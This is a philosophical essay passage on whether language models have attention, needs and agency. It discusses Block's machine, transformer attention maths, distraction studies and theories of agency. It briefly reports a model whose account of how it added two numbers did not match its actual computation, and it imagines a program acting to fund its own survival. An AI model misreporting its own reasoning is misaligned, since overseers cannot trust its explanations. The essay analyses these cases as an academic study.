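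The machine would pass Turing's test, but it only searches a list, and any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Even if a conversation had only 100 tokens, with 10 sensible choices at each position, there would be 10^100 possible conversations, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion (10^12) weights cannot hold a separate entry for each conversation it could continue, so it has to rely on regularities that apply to many conversations at once.

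This is a good reply to the claim that language models are Block's machine, but it doesn't show that the models think, since a pocket calculator can also do far more sums than it could store. Models also memorize some passages, so a particular good answer may still come from storage. Block's general point still stands, because it requires only that such a machine be conceivable.

Some philosophers still deny that intelligence depends on the internal process. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar argues that an artifact can have a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever its internal structure. He acknowledges that this standard is much lower than most experts'. Anyone who finds it obvious that Block's machine is stupid has a reason to prefer a higher one.

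### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can now partly see what happens inside a real model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced the calculations one of its models uses to answer short questions, including 36 + 59.

A child at school adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1 and adds the tens. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these results determined the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 ends in 5.

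When the researchers asked the model how it had reached its answer, it gave the school method of carrying the 1. It had learned to add during training, but its explanation resembled the ones people write for each other.

The finding is relevant to Block's argument in two ways. The model combined two partial results that would also work for other sums, so it did not simply look up the answer. But it did not add the way its explanation described, so correct answers with sensible explanations are poor evidence of how a model works.

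This is weaker evidence about whether the model is an intelligent agent. Many adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 36 and 60 and subtracting 1, and we don't think less of them for not using the school method. People can also be wrong about their own thinking, and the chicken-sexer can't explain hers at all. Supporting the tool view requires evidence that the model has no needs of its own, which a diagram of how it adds two numbers doesn't provide.

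### Seven fault lines

Quattrociocchi and colleagues think people and models differ much more fundamentally than in how they add numbers. They divide human judgment into seven stages, match each with a stage in a language model, and find a "fault line" at every one. Their paper is a conceptual comparison that draws on other people's experiments.

| Fault line | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
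| Grounding | Start from what they perceive, including faces, voices and gestures | Start from text, or from images and sound already turned into numbers |
| Parsing | Pick out objects, intentions and threats in a situation | Split text mechanically into tokens |
| Experience | Use memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds | Use statistical associations between words |
| Motivation | Think under the direction of emotions, goals and values | Calculate, with no aims of their own |
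| Causality | Reason about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | Rely on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Monitor their uncertainty and can withhold judgment | Have no such monitor and must always produce an output |
| Value | Express who they are in a judgment and live with its consequences | Predict words, with nothing at stake |

The paper describes a model's answer as a random walk from token to token, in which a conclusion is only the place where the walk ends. In this walk, a true continuation differs from a false one only in how probable it is. Users get a fluent answer and feel that they know something, although nobody has judged the answer. The paper calls this condition "Epistemia" and holds that it persists even when the answers are accurate.

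The random walk is a fair description of how a model's program picks tokens, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at the probabilities. After "36 + 59 =", the token "95" was probable because the network had estimated the sum's approximate size and computed its last digit. In other cases, the probabilities might come from shallow associations between words, or from something closer to a causal model. The random walk describes either case equally well, so it cannot support the claim that models track only patterns in text.

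To support that claim, the paper cites experiments, including some in which models did much worse when they had to reason about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. This evidence is relevant, but it concerns only the models tested, and a later model might do better. The paper also maintains that accurate output would not remove the underlying gap, so its argument cannot depend much on these failures.

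*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) criticizes the comparison for including a body, a society and its institutions on the human side but only the core that generates text on the machine side. The premises therefore largely create the gap that the analysis finds. For example, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that a model with only a transcript may take the threat "say that again and see what happens" as neutral, whereas people would hear the tense voice and see the speaker's face. But a person with only the transcript would lack those cues too.

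The row on motivation has a similar weakness. It sets human emotions and goals beside the arithmetic of a network's layers. Someone could describe the human side at the same level, as charged particles crossing nerve cell membranes, and no goals would appear there. It would be fair to look for goals in both at the same level. Quattrociocchi and colleagues do deny that training by rewards gives a model goals, since they think it only adjusts statistical tendencies. The tool view depends most on this claim, but the list of stages does not establish it.

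### A different kind of intelligence

Even if all seven differences are real, it doesn't follow that models lack intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* distinguishes outward familiarity (acting as we do on tasks that require intelligence) from inward familiarity (doing so by the same mechanisms). Turing's test measures outward familiarity, and only in conversation. An octopus is less familiar than a dog in both respects, but few people conclude that octopuses are stupid.

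The paper compares machine intelligence to flight, which evolved separately in several lineages. Wings that developed independently work differently and fail under different conditions, yet they all count as wings. Image classifiers, the programs that label pictures, also fail under different conditions than people do. An engineer can make a classifier mistake a strawberry for a poodle by changing the picture in ways that no person would notice. Researchers have found that the programs respond consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, which counts against critics who take such mistakes as proof that the program never understood the category. Humans make comparable mistakes when they see optical illusions, and those mistakes would seem just as foolish to a being that was immune to them.

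This answers the argument from odd mistakes very well. It doesn't answer Montemayor, who objects that AI systems lack needs, not that their methods are unfamiliar. The paper agrees with him that an AI system's makers impose its goals and that it doesn't share the needs of living things, but it doesn't think intelligence requires such needs or goals of one's own. So the two sides could agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it is intelligent.

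### The argument from whole behaviour

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) deny that we need to examine a system's internal workings at all. They defend their Whole Hog Thesis, that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent with beliefs, desires, knowledge and plans. If they are right, current systems already have the agency that Montemayor thinks they lack.

Their argument starts from ordinary observation. Someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, and it understands the question and answers "Paris". It also makes plans, corrects mistakes and gives reasons. They then argue that whoever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and whoever knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, actions come with intentions, and intentions come with goals. Anyone who accepts that ChatGPT understands and answers questions will therefore find it hard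 to deny that it has beliefs and goals.

They have a sharp reply to the claim that a chatbot is "just" a text predictor. A banknote is made of dyed linen and cotton, but that doesn't mean it is just linen and cotton and has no value. To justify the word "just", a critic would have to show that prediction explains everything the system does without mentioning understanding. Leaving understanding out of what needs explaining would assume the conclusion.

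They don't see Block's machine as a problem, because they offer behaviour only as evidence of a mind, not as what constitutes one. If we find Jones standing over a body with a knife, we conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent explanation is possible. Likewise, they argue, being able to conceive of a machine that talks without thinking gives us no reason to doubt that ChatGPT thinks.

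The weak point is the reliability of our observations. Cappelen and Dever think that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy, since we hardly ever mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a machine. They add that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly, if at all. But people acquired this record when almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Henry is also very good at identifying barns until he reaches the district of fakes. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) agrees with earlier work that people's judgments about chatbots reflect anthropomorphizing assumptions, which is a reason to doubt our accuracy with chatbots in particular.

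The example of Jones also changes if we learn that a film crew is working in the building, because there could then be an innocent explanation. The case of language models is similar. Developers train them on an enormous amount of text by people who had beliefs and desires, so we would expect the models to produce text that sounds as if it came from a believer whether or not they believe anything.

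Cappelen and Dever could answer that the training may have worked by producing beliefs, and the film-crew comparison doesn't rule this out. They also reasonably ask critics to name a feature, show that a mind requires it, and show that machines lack it. Montemayor accepts this task and proposes that the missing feature is having needs.

### What would change the classification?

A critic might object that nobody could test for this feature. If two systems behave the same way in every possible situation, including in what they say about their own needs, the distinction between them would make no observable difference.

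Montemayor replies that reliability and cognitive integration are both measurable, and that scientists already measure attention. In a test, a crash like his coffee-fetching machine's would be a sign of poor integration.

But a crash is a different result. If poor integration always shows up in behaviour, a poorly integrated system was never extensionally equivalent to a person, and the tests were too narrow to reveal the difference. If it doesn't always show up, we have to look inside the system. In practice, both behavioural and internal evidence are useful, because equivalence on a finite set of tests doesn't guarantee equivalence on the next one. Someone who doubts that a model has needs can start by testing it in situations its developers didn't prepare it for.

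Montemayor puts great weight on choosing problems, so it would be informative to observe what a system does when nobody has set it one. If it kept returning to the same questions across very different conversations, and did somewhat worse at its assigned tasks to pursue them, that would be some evidence that it has needs. Interests that changed completely with each new instruction would be evidence against this. Behaviour alone would not be decisive, because training could have produced persistent interests by copying people who have them.

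Intervening on a system's internal states would provide stronger evidence. A hungry rat notices the smell of food, while a well-fed one mostly ignores it, which is good reason to say that the rat's attention serves a need. Researchers could look for an internal state in an AI system that plays the same role as hunger. They could then change that state while keeping the instructions constant, and check whether the system selected different information and whether it acted to restore the state. If the system did both across many unrelated tasks, it would be much harder to call it merely extensionally equivalent. If only the instructions determined what it selected, Montemayor's classification would have good support.

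He traces human needs to evolution, and no human being chose those needs. If he objected that such a state would not be the system's own need because developers had put it there, he would have to explain why a need produced by natural selection is the agent's own but one produced by training is not.

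## Attention in minds and attention in transformers

Montemayor's third premise is that the agency knowledge requires is attention that serves a need, like the hungry rat's. If the transformer calculation called "attention" were attention in this psychological sense, the premise would support counting the chatbot as a knower.

### Selection, inhibition and guidance

A doctor listens to a patient's chest in a noisy ward. She selects the sound of his breathing, suppresses the conversation at the next bed, and moves the stethoscope according to what she hears. Psychologists call this attention voluntary because it follows her intention. If a nurse drops a tray, the crash captures the doctor's attention whether or not she intends it to.

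Twentieth-century psychologists explained such selection mainly by limited capacity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Attention*, Donald Broadbent took the idea from communications engineering in 1958, when the telephone exchange was a natural model for the mind. He proposed that a large system registers the simple properties of everything that reaches the senses, and a much smaller system then works out what things are and what they mean. For his followers, paying attention to something meant letting it through the bottleneck between the two. This fits ordinary experience quite well. While reading, you can hear that people are talking in the next room, but you have to listen to find out what they are saying, and then you lose your place in the book.

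Broadbent's theory implies that the meaning of ignored items cannot affect people, but experiments showed that it influences their later responses even when they are unaware of it. His rivals held that the brain analyses nearly everything and that attention determines only what reaches awareness and working memory. That was also wrong, because attention changes activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, an early relay between the retina and the visual cortex. Nilli Lavie's load theory combines the two views. A demanding visual task uses up capacity early, so the brain processes little else, while an easy task leaves capacity for distractions.

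If minds needed attention only because their capacity is limited, a sufficiently powerful computer could do without it, and its absence would hardly show a lack of intelligence. But other theorists explain selection without relying on limited capacity. Some explain it by competition between streams of processing, and others by the need to act coherently. Montemayor draws on a theory of the second kind.

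### Two balls and two legs

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, the philosopher Wayne Wu imagines someone looking at a football and a basketball. She can kick either ball with either leg, so she has four possible actions, and she can perform only one at a time. Unless something selects one ball and one leg, she does nothing. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem, because an agent usually faces many possible inputs and many possible responses.

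Real situations are much harder. Someone kicking a ball must use information about its location and the position of her own legs, while ignoring the ball's colour and texture. Thinking raises the same problem. To recall the capital of Germany, she has to retrieve what she remembers about Germany and ignore what she remembers about France.

Even if the player had the brainpower to process everything needed for all four kicks, she couldn't kick both balls with both legs at once. Wu concludes that attention is necessary because of limits on action, of which limits on processing are only one example. A powerful computer that had to act would therefore need to select too.

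Attention requires more than selection. A machine that sorts gum balls by size and a single neuron that responds to one stimulus both select, but neither attends to anything. In an intentional action, the agent's intention helps to cause the selection, and the selected information guides her response. A player picks out the football because she intends to kick it. If what she selected were unconnected to what she wanted, her behaviour would be inexplicable. This is why Wu counts attending as something the agent does. Sometimes it is the whole action, as when a concertgoer keeps her eyes still and follows one violin through the orchestra.

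Much of this work happens in parts of the brain that a person knows nothing about. When she reaches for a glass, she intends only to pick it up, while her visual system selects details such as its exact width and position. Wu argues that this selection is still in some way hers, because otherwise something other than her own perception would be guiding her hand, and she plainly reaches for the glass as she perceives it. A subsystem's selection can therefore be the basis of the whole person's attention.

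Involuntary attention fits Wu's account less easily. A driver who means to turn left for milk may turn right, towards home, out of habit. Wu describes this as misdirected attention, because she selected and acted on the wrong thing. When a sudden event captures attention, he requires only that the object be available to guide an action and that some selection actually take place. He imagines a creature that registers three objects and then a fourth that looks brighter. He argues that if the creature could do nothing with this difference, it would represent a brighter object without attending to it.

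*A dilemma for 'selection-for-action'* argues that Wu's theory either leaves out clear cases of captured attention or includes them and also counts many inattentive episodes as attentive. In *Attention as Selection for Action*, a challenge that shares Wu's title, Henry asks whether attending is an action or a reflex. If every action requires attention and attending is an action, attending requires a further act of attending, and so on without end. If attending is a reflex, the agent seems to have no part in the selection. Henry thinks Wu's account can be developed to avoid this problem.

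One way to avoid the regress is to deny that attending comes before the action. Wu, in *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, describes attention as a part of action, so the player doesn't select the ball in a separate act before kicking it. *Problems for Selection Problems* maintains that a regress remains, because forming an intention solves one selection problem and carrying it out creates more. It also argues that some intentional actions have causes that leave no alternative, and so nothing to select.

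These objections threaten the claim that attention simply is selection for action, which Wu defends in a later book, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The tool view does not need that claim, only the contrast between the player and the gum-ball sorter, which Wu explains by the player's motives. That explanation fits captured attention, as with the dropped tray, less well, because such attention is at best indirectly connected with motives.

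### Why Montemayor thinks attention is enough

Montemayor makes a stronger claim than Wu. He holds that attention is both necessary and sufficient for epistemic agency, and he argues for this mainly through inference, which he regards as the clearest case of being responsible for what one believes. A doctor who notices a fever and a stiff neck and concludes that the patient may have meningitis has made an inference. His argument runs roughly as follows:

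1. An epistemic agent is responsible for the conclusions she draws.
2. She is responsible for them because inferring is a mental action under her control.
3. The control must belong to her as a whole. Her retinas process information, but they draw no conclusions.
4. Attention provides this control. It picks out the relevant premises, ignores the rest and leads her to a conclusion that meets a need.
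5. Attention can do this without conscious reflection.

So an agent cannot infer without attention, and with it she needs no further faculty to be responsible for her conclusions.

His main opponent is the philosopher Paul Boghossian, who agrees that inference is a mental action for which the thinker is responsible. Boghossian adds that the thinker must take her premises to support her conclusion, and that this "taking" ultimately rests on a conscious intuition. On his account, young children can infer, but animals and computers only do something similar.

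Montemayor replies with the example of grammar. An English speaker can tell at once that "the big red ball" sounds right and "the red big ball" does not. She follows a rule about adjective order, but her habit probably didn't begin as a conscious intuition of that rule. If such judgments are reasonable, conscious intuition cannot be what makes them reasonable.

He also claims that attention avoids a regress about rules. If the doctor could infer only by accepting a rule of inference, then to apply that rule to this patient she would need a second rule about when to apply the first, then a third, and so on. Attention can guide her thinking without her consulting a rule at each step.

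Montemayor's account also covers bad inferences. He cites experiments in which racial bias led people to mistake hand tools for guns. The bias directed their attention without their awareness, but he still holds them responsible. This is a difficult case for his idea of control. Some people with such a bias sincerely want to be rid of it, and it isn't obvious that they control their attention when the bias keeps directing it against their will. He could say that control belongs to the agent's whole system of needs and habits, but that is a much weaker sense of control than the one in the doctor example.

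The argument that attention is necessary for inference is an argument to the best explanation. Attention explains control over inference better than a feeling of certainty does, but this doesn't exclude every other explanation. The argument that attention is sufficient for inference has a different weakness. A student can concentrate on exactly the two lines of a proof that matter and still fail to see what follows from them. Montemayor's "inferential attention" does suffice for inference, but partly because it includes moving from the premises to the conclusion.

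Something similar is true of motives. His definition of attention already refers to an agent's needs, so his statement that only agents can attend is nearly true by definition. Such a definition is fine, but it doesn't establish whether a particular machine has needs.

### How a transformer calculates attention

The engineers' meaning of "attention" is exact. In *Attention Is All You Need (2017)*, Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer and gave this formula:

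Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Inside the network, a list of numbers, or vector, represents each token. The network multiplies this vector by three sets of weights that it learned in training, which produces three new vectors for every token:

- The query represents what the current token is looking for, loosely speaking. The queries form the rows of Q.
- The key is what other tokens' queries are compared with. The keys form the rows of K.
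- The value is the information the token will pass on. The values form the rows of V.

QKᵀ compares every query with every key by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. d is how many numbers a query or key contains.

Suppose that the text so far consists of "patient", "coughed" and "she", and that the model is processing "she". All the figures here are invented, and d is only 4. The query for "she" is (2, 0, 1, 1), and the calculation goes like this:

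| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| coughed | (0, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| she | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The last two columns show the softmax step, which *On Dimension-Free Transformer (2025)* writes out in full. For each scaled score x, the network calculates eˣ and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, here 11.11. The resulting weights are positive and add to 1.

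Finally, the network uses the weights to average the values. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the result is

0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1) = (0.76, 0.33)

The network applies another learned transformation to this result and adds it to the existing vector for "she". That vector now contains a good deal of information from "patient", which helps the model continue the text correctly.

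Without the division by √d, the scores would have been 4, 2 and 0, and "patient" would have received a weight of about 0.87. In real models d is much larger, so the raw scores tend to be larger too. Softmax would then often give nearly all the weight to a single token, and training would adjust the network very slowly.

*Machine Learning (2025)* explains that each attention module in a transformer runs several such calculations in parallel, each with its own learned transformations. One might link a pronoun to its noun while another gives most weight to the preceding word. A model that generates text also prevents each token from using later ones.

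### How far the two are alike

| Function | Attention in a person or animal | Transformer attention |
|---|---|---|
| What it selects | Objects, places, features, memories or thoughts, for use in a response | A weighted mixture of information from tokens |
| What happens to the rest | The mind suppresses it, though some of it has effects outside awareness | It receives a low weight, which softmax never makes exactly zero |
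| What sets the priority | Intentions, needs and habits, or a sudden event | The learned weights, applied to the current text |
| Limit on capacity | Action is limited, and on many theories processing is too | The weights sum to 1, but the network still calculates every score |
| Motive | Present in voluntary attention | None appears in the formula |

The two kinds of attention are most similar in selection and suppression. Because the weights must add up to 1, a token can lose weight even if its own score stays the same. If the scaled score of "coughed" rose from 1 to 2, the weight of "patient" would fall from 0.67 to 0.47. This looks like the competition that some psychologists use to explain attention.

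But engineers can remove the competition. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks (2018)* tries the sigmoid function instead for tasks in which the items shouldn't compete, such as answering questions about pictures. With the sigmoid, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and raising one score doesn't change the other weights. Engineers would still call the calculation attention, so competition isn't essential to their concept.

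The two differ more in capacity. Broadbent's bottleneck spares a small system from analysing everything, whereas a standard transformer compares every token's query with the key of every token it may use. A text of 1,000 tokens requires about half a million comparisons in each parallel calculation. A low weight saves no work, because the network must calculate the score before it can assign the weight. The total weight of 1 limits the tokens' influence, but the amount of processing is the same however the network distributes that weight.

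The doctor's priorities and the transformer's also come from different sources. The doctor can decide to ignore her patient's breathing and listen to his heart. A transformer's learned weights stay the same during a conversation, but a new instruction changes the queries and keys, and through them the attention weights. The instruction therefore plays a role like that of the doctor's intention, although it usually comes from a user. Montemayor, who holds that GPT-3 has no needs, calls its selection of text very "attention-like" but not genuine attention.

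### A misleading name

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has warned against drawing conclusions from words like "attention". In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she discusses "wishful mnemonics", the habit of naming parts of programs after the mental abilities that researchers hope those parts have. Montemayor extends the warning to "learning" and "knowledge". He welcomes engineers taking inspiration from psychological attention, but thinks they should keep the word for systems in which attention serves an agent's own needs.

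The warning is sound, because the formula computes a weighted average. If Vaswani and colleagues had called the calculation "weighted averaging", nobody would have taken the name as evidence that a chatbot concentrates. But a misleading name doesn't prove that the system can't concentrate, either.

A defender of machine attention can reply to critics that attention in a language model, if there is any, may belong to the whole trained system rather than to any single component, just as a description of single nerve cells wouldn't include a person's goals. Between their attention layers, transformers have other layers that transform each token's vector separately, and these may also strengthen some information and weaken other information. In an AI agent, the controlling program and the stored notes also affect which information is selected.

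Wu's theory gives this reply some support, because he allows that a subsystem's selection can be the basis of the whole subject's attention. An AI agent working on a task also faces something like the Many-Many Problem. It may have twenty search results and five tools, and it has to connect some of this information to one action rather than another. In *Movements of the Mind Post 1*, Wu says that solving such a problem involves a bias, something that tips the selection one way. Training gives a language model many such biases. Wu adds that once an agent has the inputs, outputs and biases needed to solve the problem, attention requires nothing more.

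However, he begins with an agent. A gum-ball sorter with several chutes also has many inputs, many outputs and a mechanism that biases the selection, so those three things can't be enough for attention. The absence of motives from the transformer formula still proves very little. Whether motives exist anywhere in the system depends on what its goals are and whose they are.

### Can language models ignore what is irrelevant?

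Researchers can test selection in a whole system without settling that question. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen, Misra and colleagues made about 58,000 variants of 100 school arithmetic problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. A problem about Lucy's bank balance might also mention Maria's rent. They varied whether the sentence was on the same topic, whether it used a similar name and how large its number was. OpenAI's models of the time still gave correct answers under every kind of distraction for no more than 18% of the problems they solved with a standard prompt. The models did better when told they could ignore irrelevant information.

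In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh, Shahrokhi and colleagues (2024) made the added information look more relevant. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the smaller ones still count, but some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points, and by about 17 for o1-preview, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

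Both studies are now historical, because the models they tested are long out of date. Reasoning models complicated the picture. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) used a cheaper model to search for sentences that caused mistakes, then added those sentences to problems for stronger models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They reported that adding a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer.

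Longer reasoning didn't always help. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues gave models trivial counting problems with irrelevant details. In one, the model had to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, given a 61% probability that they were particular varieties. The Claude models tested became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better, but relied too heavily on solutions to familiar problems when a question resembled one of them.

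The Stroop task is a standard psychological test of attention control. A person sees the word "red" printed in blue ink and has to name the ink colour. This is harder than when the word "blue" is printed in blue, because she must suppress her habit of reading. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models lists of such words. Like people, the models did worse when word and ink conflicted. As the lists grew longer, their accuracy on the conflicting words fell to near chance, though they still read the words and named matching colours very well. The models could evidently perceive the colours, so their difficulty was in keeping to the instruction to name the ink despite a strong tendency to read the word.

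Training can reduce such failures. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025), Yang, Huang, Zhang and colleagues built arithmetic problems with a controlled number of distracting facts. Models trained on problems with many distractors became better at ignoring them, even in kinds of problem they had not trained on. This suggests that the transformer's design does not make poor selection inevitable.

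These tests are good evidence about how well a model selects relevant information. If a model solves the kiwi problem but fails when the irrelevant detail changes, its earlier success may have depended on the usual form of school problems, in which every number matters. If it succeeds with many unfamiliar distractions, it has some general ability to tell which details matter to a question, whether or not we call the layers that produce this ability "attention".

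Error rates can't show a motive, because the experimenter decides what counts as relevant. Colour has no effect on the gum-ball sorter, while a person doing the Stroop task makes mistakes, but nobody says that the sorter pays better attention. Distraction can even be a sign of motives. A mother waiting for a call from the hospital will probably do badly at naming colours because something else matters more to her. To explain a model's mistake in the same way, a researcher would need separate evidence that the remark about cats engaged some concern of the model's own.

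## Whose goals an AI system pursues

For Montemayor, no current AI system has any concerns of its own that could distract it. The "motivations" of AI systems, he writes, "come entirely from us". His claim amounts to an argument in two steps:

1. People choose the problems an AI system works on, the data it learns from and the objective its training rewards.
2. A system whose problems, data and objective come from other people's choices pursues those people's goals and none of its own.

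So any success the system has serves human needs.

The first step is roughly true, although developers now leave much of the detail to machines. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) describes how one model can grade each step of another's reasoning during training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a large model to write about 800,000 chains of reasoning, then trained smaller models on them. In constitutional AI, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles, but people wrote the principles and decided to run the procedure.

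The second step combines separate questions:

- Origin: where did the goal come from?
- Guidance: does the goal now guide what the system does?
- Stakes: does it matter to the system whether it reaches the goal?

Who set a goal, whether it guides behaviour, and whether the system has anything at stake are separate questions. People gave a chess program the goal of checkmate, which guides every move, but the program has nothing at stake in the game. A patient under anaesthetic has a great deal at stake in her oxygen supply, although no goal is guiding her behaviour. A woman who became a doctor because her parents insisted has a goal that came from others, but it guides her work and she would be miserable if she failed.

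### A hierarchy of needs

Montemayor is mainly interested in stakes. He divides the basic needs of agents into four kinds:

- Representational needs: to represent the surroundings accurately enough to act in them.
- Biological needs: to keep the organism healthy.
- Emotional needs: to respond to the feelings that organize social life and make it engaging.
- Rational needs: to give other agents reasons for what one does, as consistently as possible.

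He develops this list partly from the work of the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who originally ranked human needs in five levels, from food and safety up to "self-actualization". In the lower four levels, motivation falls as a person satisfies the need, as when someone stops looking for food after dinner. In the highest level, motivation rises as the need is satisfied. For example, a violinist who plays well usually wants to play better.

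The ranking matters because it determines what counts as success. Montemayor takes an example from Stuart Russell in which a man's ambition is to stand on the summit of Mount Everest, and a helpful machine flies him there by helicopter. The machine achieves the goal as stated, but the man wanted to climb the mountain himself, because his goal was part of a larger need for autonomy. An AI agent that monitors a patient's temperature, by contrast, follows an instruction that doesn't come from any need of its own.

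A current chatbot could probably predict that the climber would not want the helicopter. That ability would be useful, but it doesn't require the chatbot to have priorities of its own, just as a travel agent can plan an excellent climb without any interest in mountains.

Montemayor also treats needs as a measure of intelligence. He follows the eighteenth-century French materialist Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who held that organisms with more needs have more means of satisfying them, those with fewer needs have less intelligence, and beings with no needs have no minds. Montemayor concludes from this that no current AI is intelligent.

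Counting needs is a poor way to measure intelligence. A person who develops diabetes acquires new needs but does not become more intelligent. Counting only cognitive needs would avoid that result, but it's unclear how to count them. Curiosity about chess and curiosity about music could be two needs or one.

La Mettrie's evidence is also limited because he compared only plants, animals and people. Needs and intelligence evolved together in living things, so we can't infer from a correlation between them whether one could exist without the other. An AI system might be the first case of intelligence without needs. Montemayor would deny that such a system was intelligent, but he can't use La Mettrie's comparison to prove it.

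### A system that keeps itself going

Barandiaran and Almendros say more precisely what it takes for something to be at stake. They work in a tradition that explains minds through living bodies and their activity. Most definitions of agency, they note, involve a system that does something by itself according to goals or norms. They analyse this into three conditions:

- Individuality: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its environment.
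- Normativity: what it needs in order to continue makes some things good for it and others bad.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with the environment, which it regulates according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar satisfies all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its own parts and the membrane around them. Sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad, whatever any observer thinks, because sugar keeps this process going and poison damages it. The bacterium also regulates its own movement to reach more sugar. This last condition excludes help from outside. If a nurse turns a patient over in bed, the movement serves the patient's needs, but it isn't the patient's action.

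The conditions don't strictly require metabolism. Barandiaran and Almendros think habits can also form a self-sustaining system, in which acting on a habit strengthens it and supports other habits. Someone who struggles to write a good philosophy paper is partly maintaining her identity as a philosopher, and this identity gives her standards that biology does not.

They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions completely. It's hard to say what the individual would be. The candidates are the text passing through the network, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it calculates. None of them produces or sustains itself. Training reduces error measured against a standard from outside the model, and a wrong answer doesn't threaten the model's existence.

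They are less strict about interactional asymmetry. A bare model only reacts to a prompt, but its output becomes part of its next input, so it can partly change its own course. Memory, planning and tools increase this effect. They compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and regains some agency by leaving himself notes.

They propose that ChatGPT is an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks. It carries out operations that outsiders can interpret as means to an end, whereas agents act with purposes of their own. The operations have the structure of purposeful behaviour because the model learned from texts written by people who had purposes. This explains why a chatbot can produce a sensible plan for treating a fever without wanting anyone to recover.

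Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a model doesn't notice its mistakes unless a user prompts it to look for them. This is less true now, because models trained to reason at length often correct a step without a further prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that this behavior also comes from an external reward, so the change needn't affect their conclusion.

A harder case would be a program that sells translations to pay for its own server. The hosting company deletes it if its account runs out of money, so it has conditions for survival and can act to meet them. It doesn't make its own hardware, but people also depend on things they don't make, such as oxygen. The theory doesn't specify exactly how much of itself a system must produce, so a defender would have to explain why this program doesn't produce enough.

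### Goals that an individual acquires

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, want a threshold for agency that requires neither life nor consciousness. For them, agents are systems that things can be "up to". It isn't up to a cat whether it sheds hair, but it can be up to the cat whether it pushes a glass off the table. What is up to an agent depends on three factors:

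- its accessible history, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its adaptive repertoire, meaning the ways in which it can interact with its environment;
- its external environment.

These factors influence the agent's actions and goals, which in turn change the factors. Two cats may start with similar tendencies but behave differently after a few years because different things have happened to them. Someone who knows cats can predict roughly, but not exactly, what either will do.

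On this account, every autonomous system starts with goals that a designer or, metaphorically, "mother nature" has given it, but an agent also develops new ones. A capuchin monkey, for example, starts with the goal of finding food and learns from other monkeys to crack things open with a stone. It may then try to crack objects it has never seen another monkey open.

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil disagree with Barandiaran and Almendros about the simplest organisms. They think a single-celled organism regulates itself but isn't an agent, because its reactions seem to depend on its species and not on what it has experienced as an individual. So a bacterium is a model agent on one account and not an agent at all on the other. A critic of the tool view could reasonably ask why only machines should have to satisfy both.

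Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's verdict on language models is "not yet". They discuss a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues in which language models controlled the inhabitants of a simulated village called Smallville. Each character started with a paragraph describing its identity and relationships. The characters stored memories and made plans, and their actions changed their surroundings and their later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think a case can be made that the characters were genuine agents within the simulation. Park and colleagues compared them to animated Disney characters. The characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events.

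van Lier and Muñoz-Gil contrast the village with Coscientist, a system that used a language model to search the web and run chemical experiments in a real laboratory. A person told it which reaction to perform, and it worked out how. They regard it as more of a tool than an agent, but suggest that combining its access to the world with the memory of the Smallville characters might produce an artificial agent.

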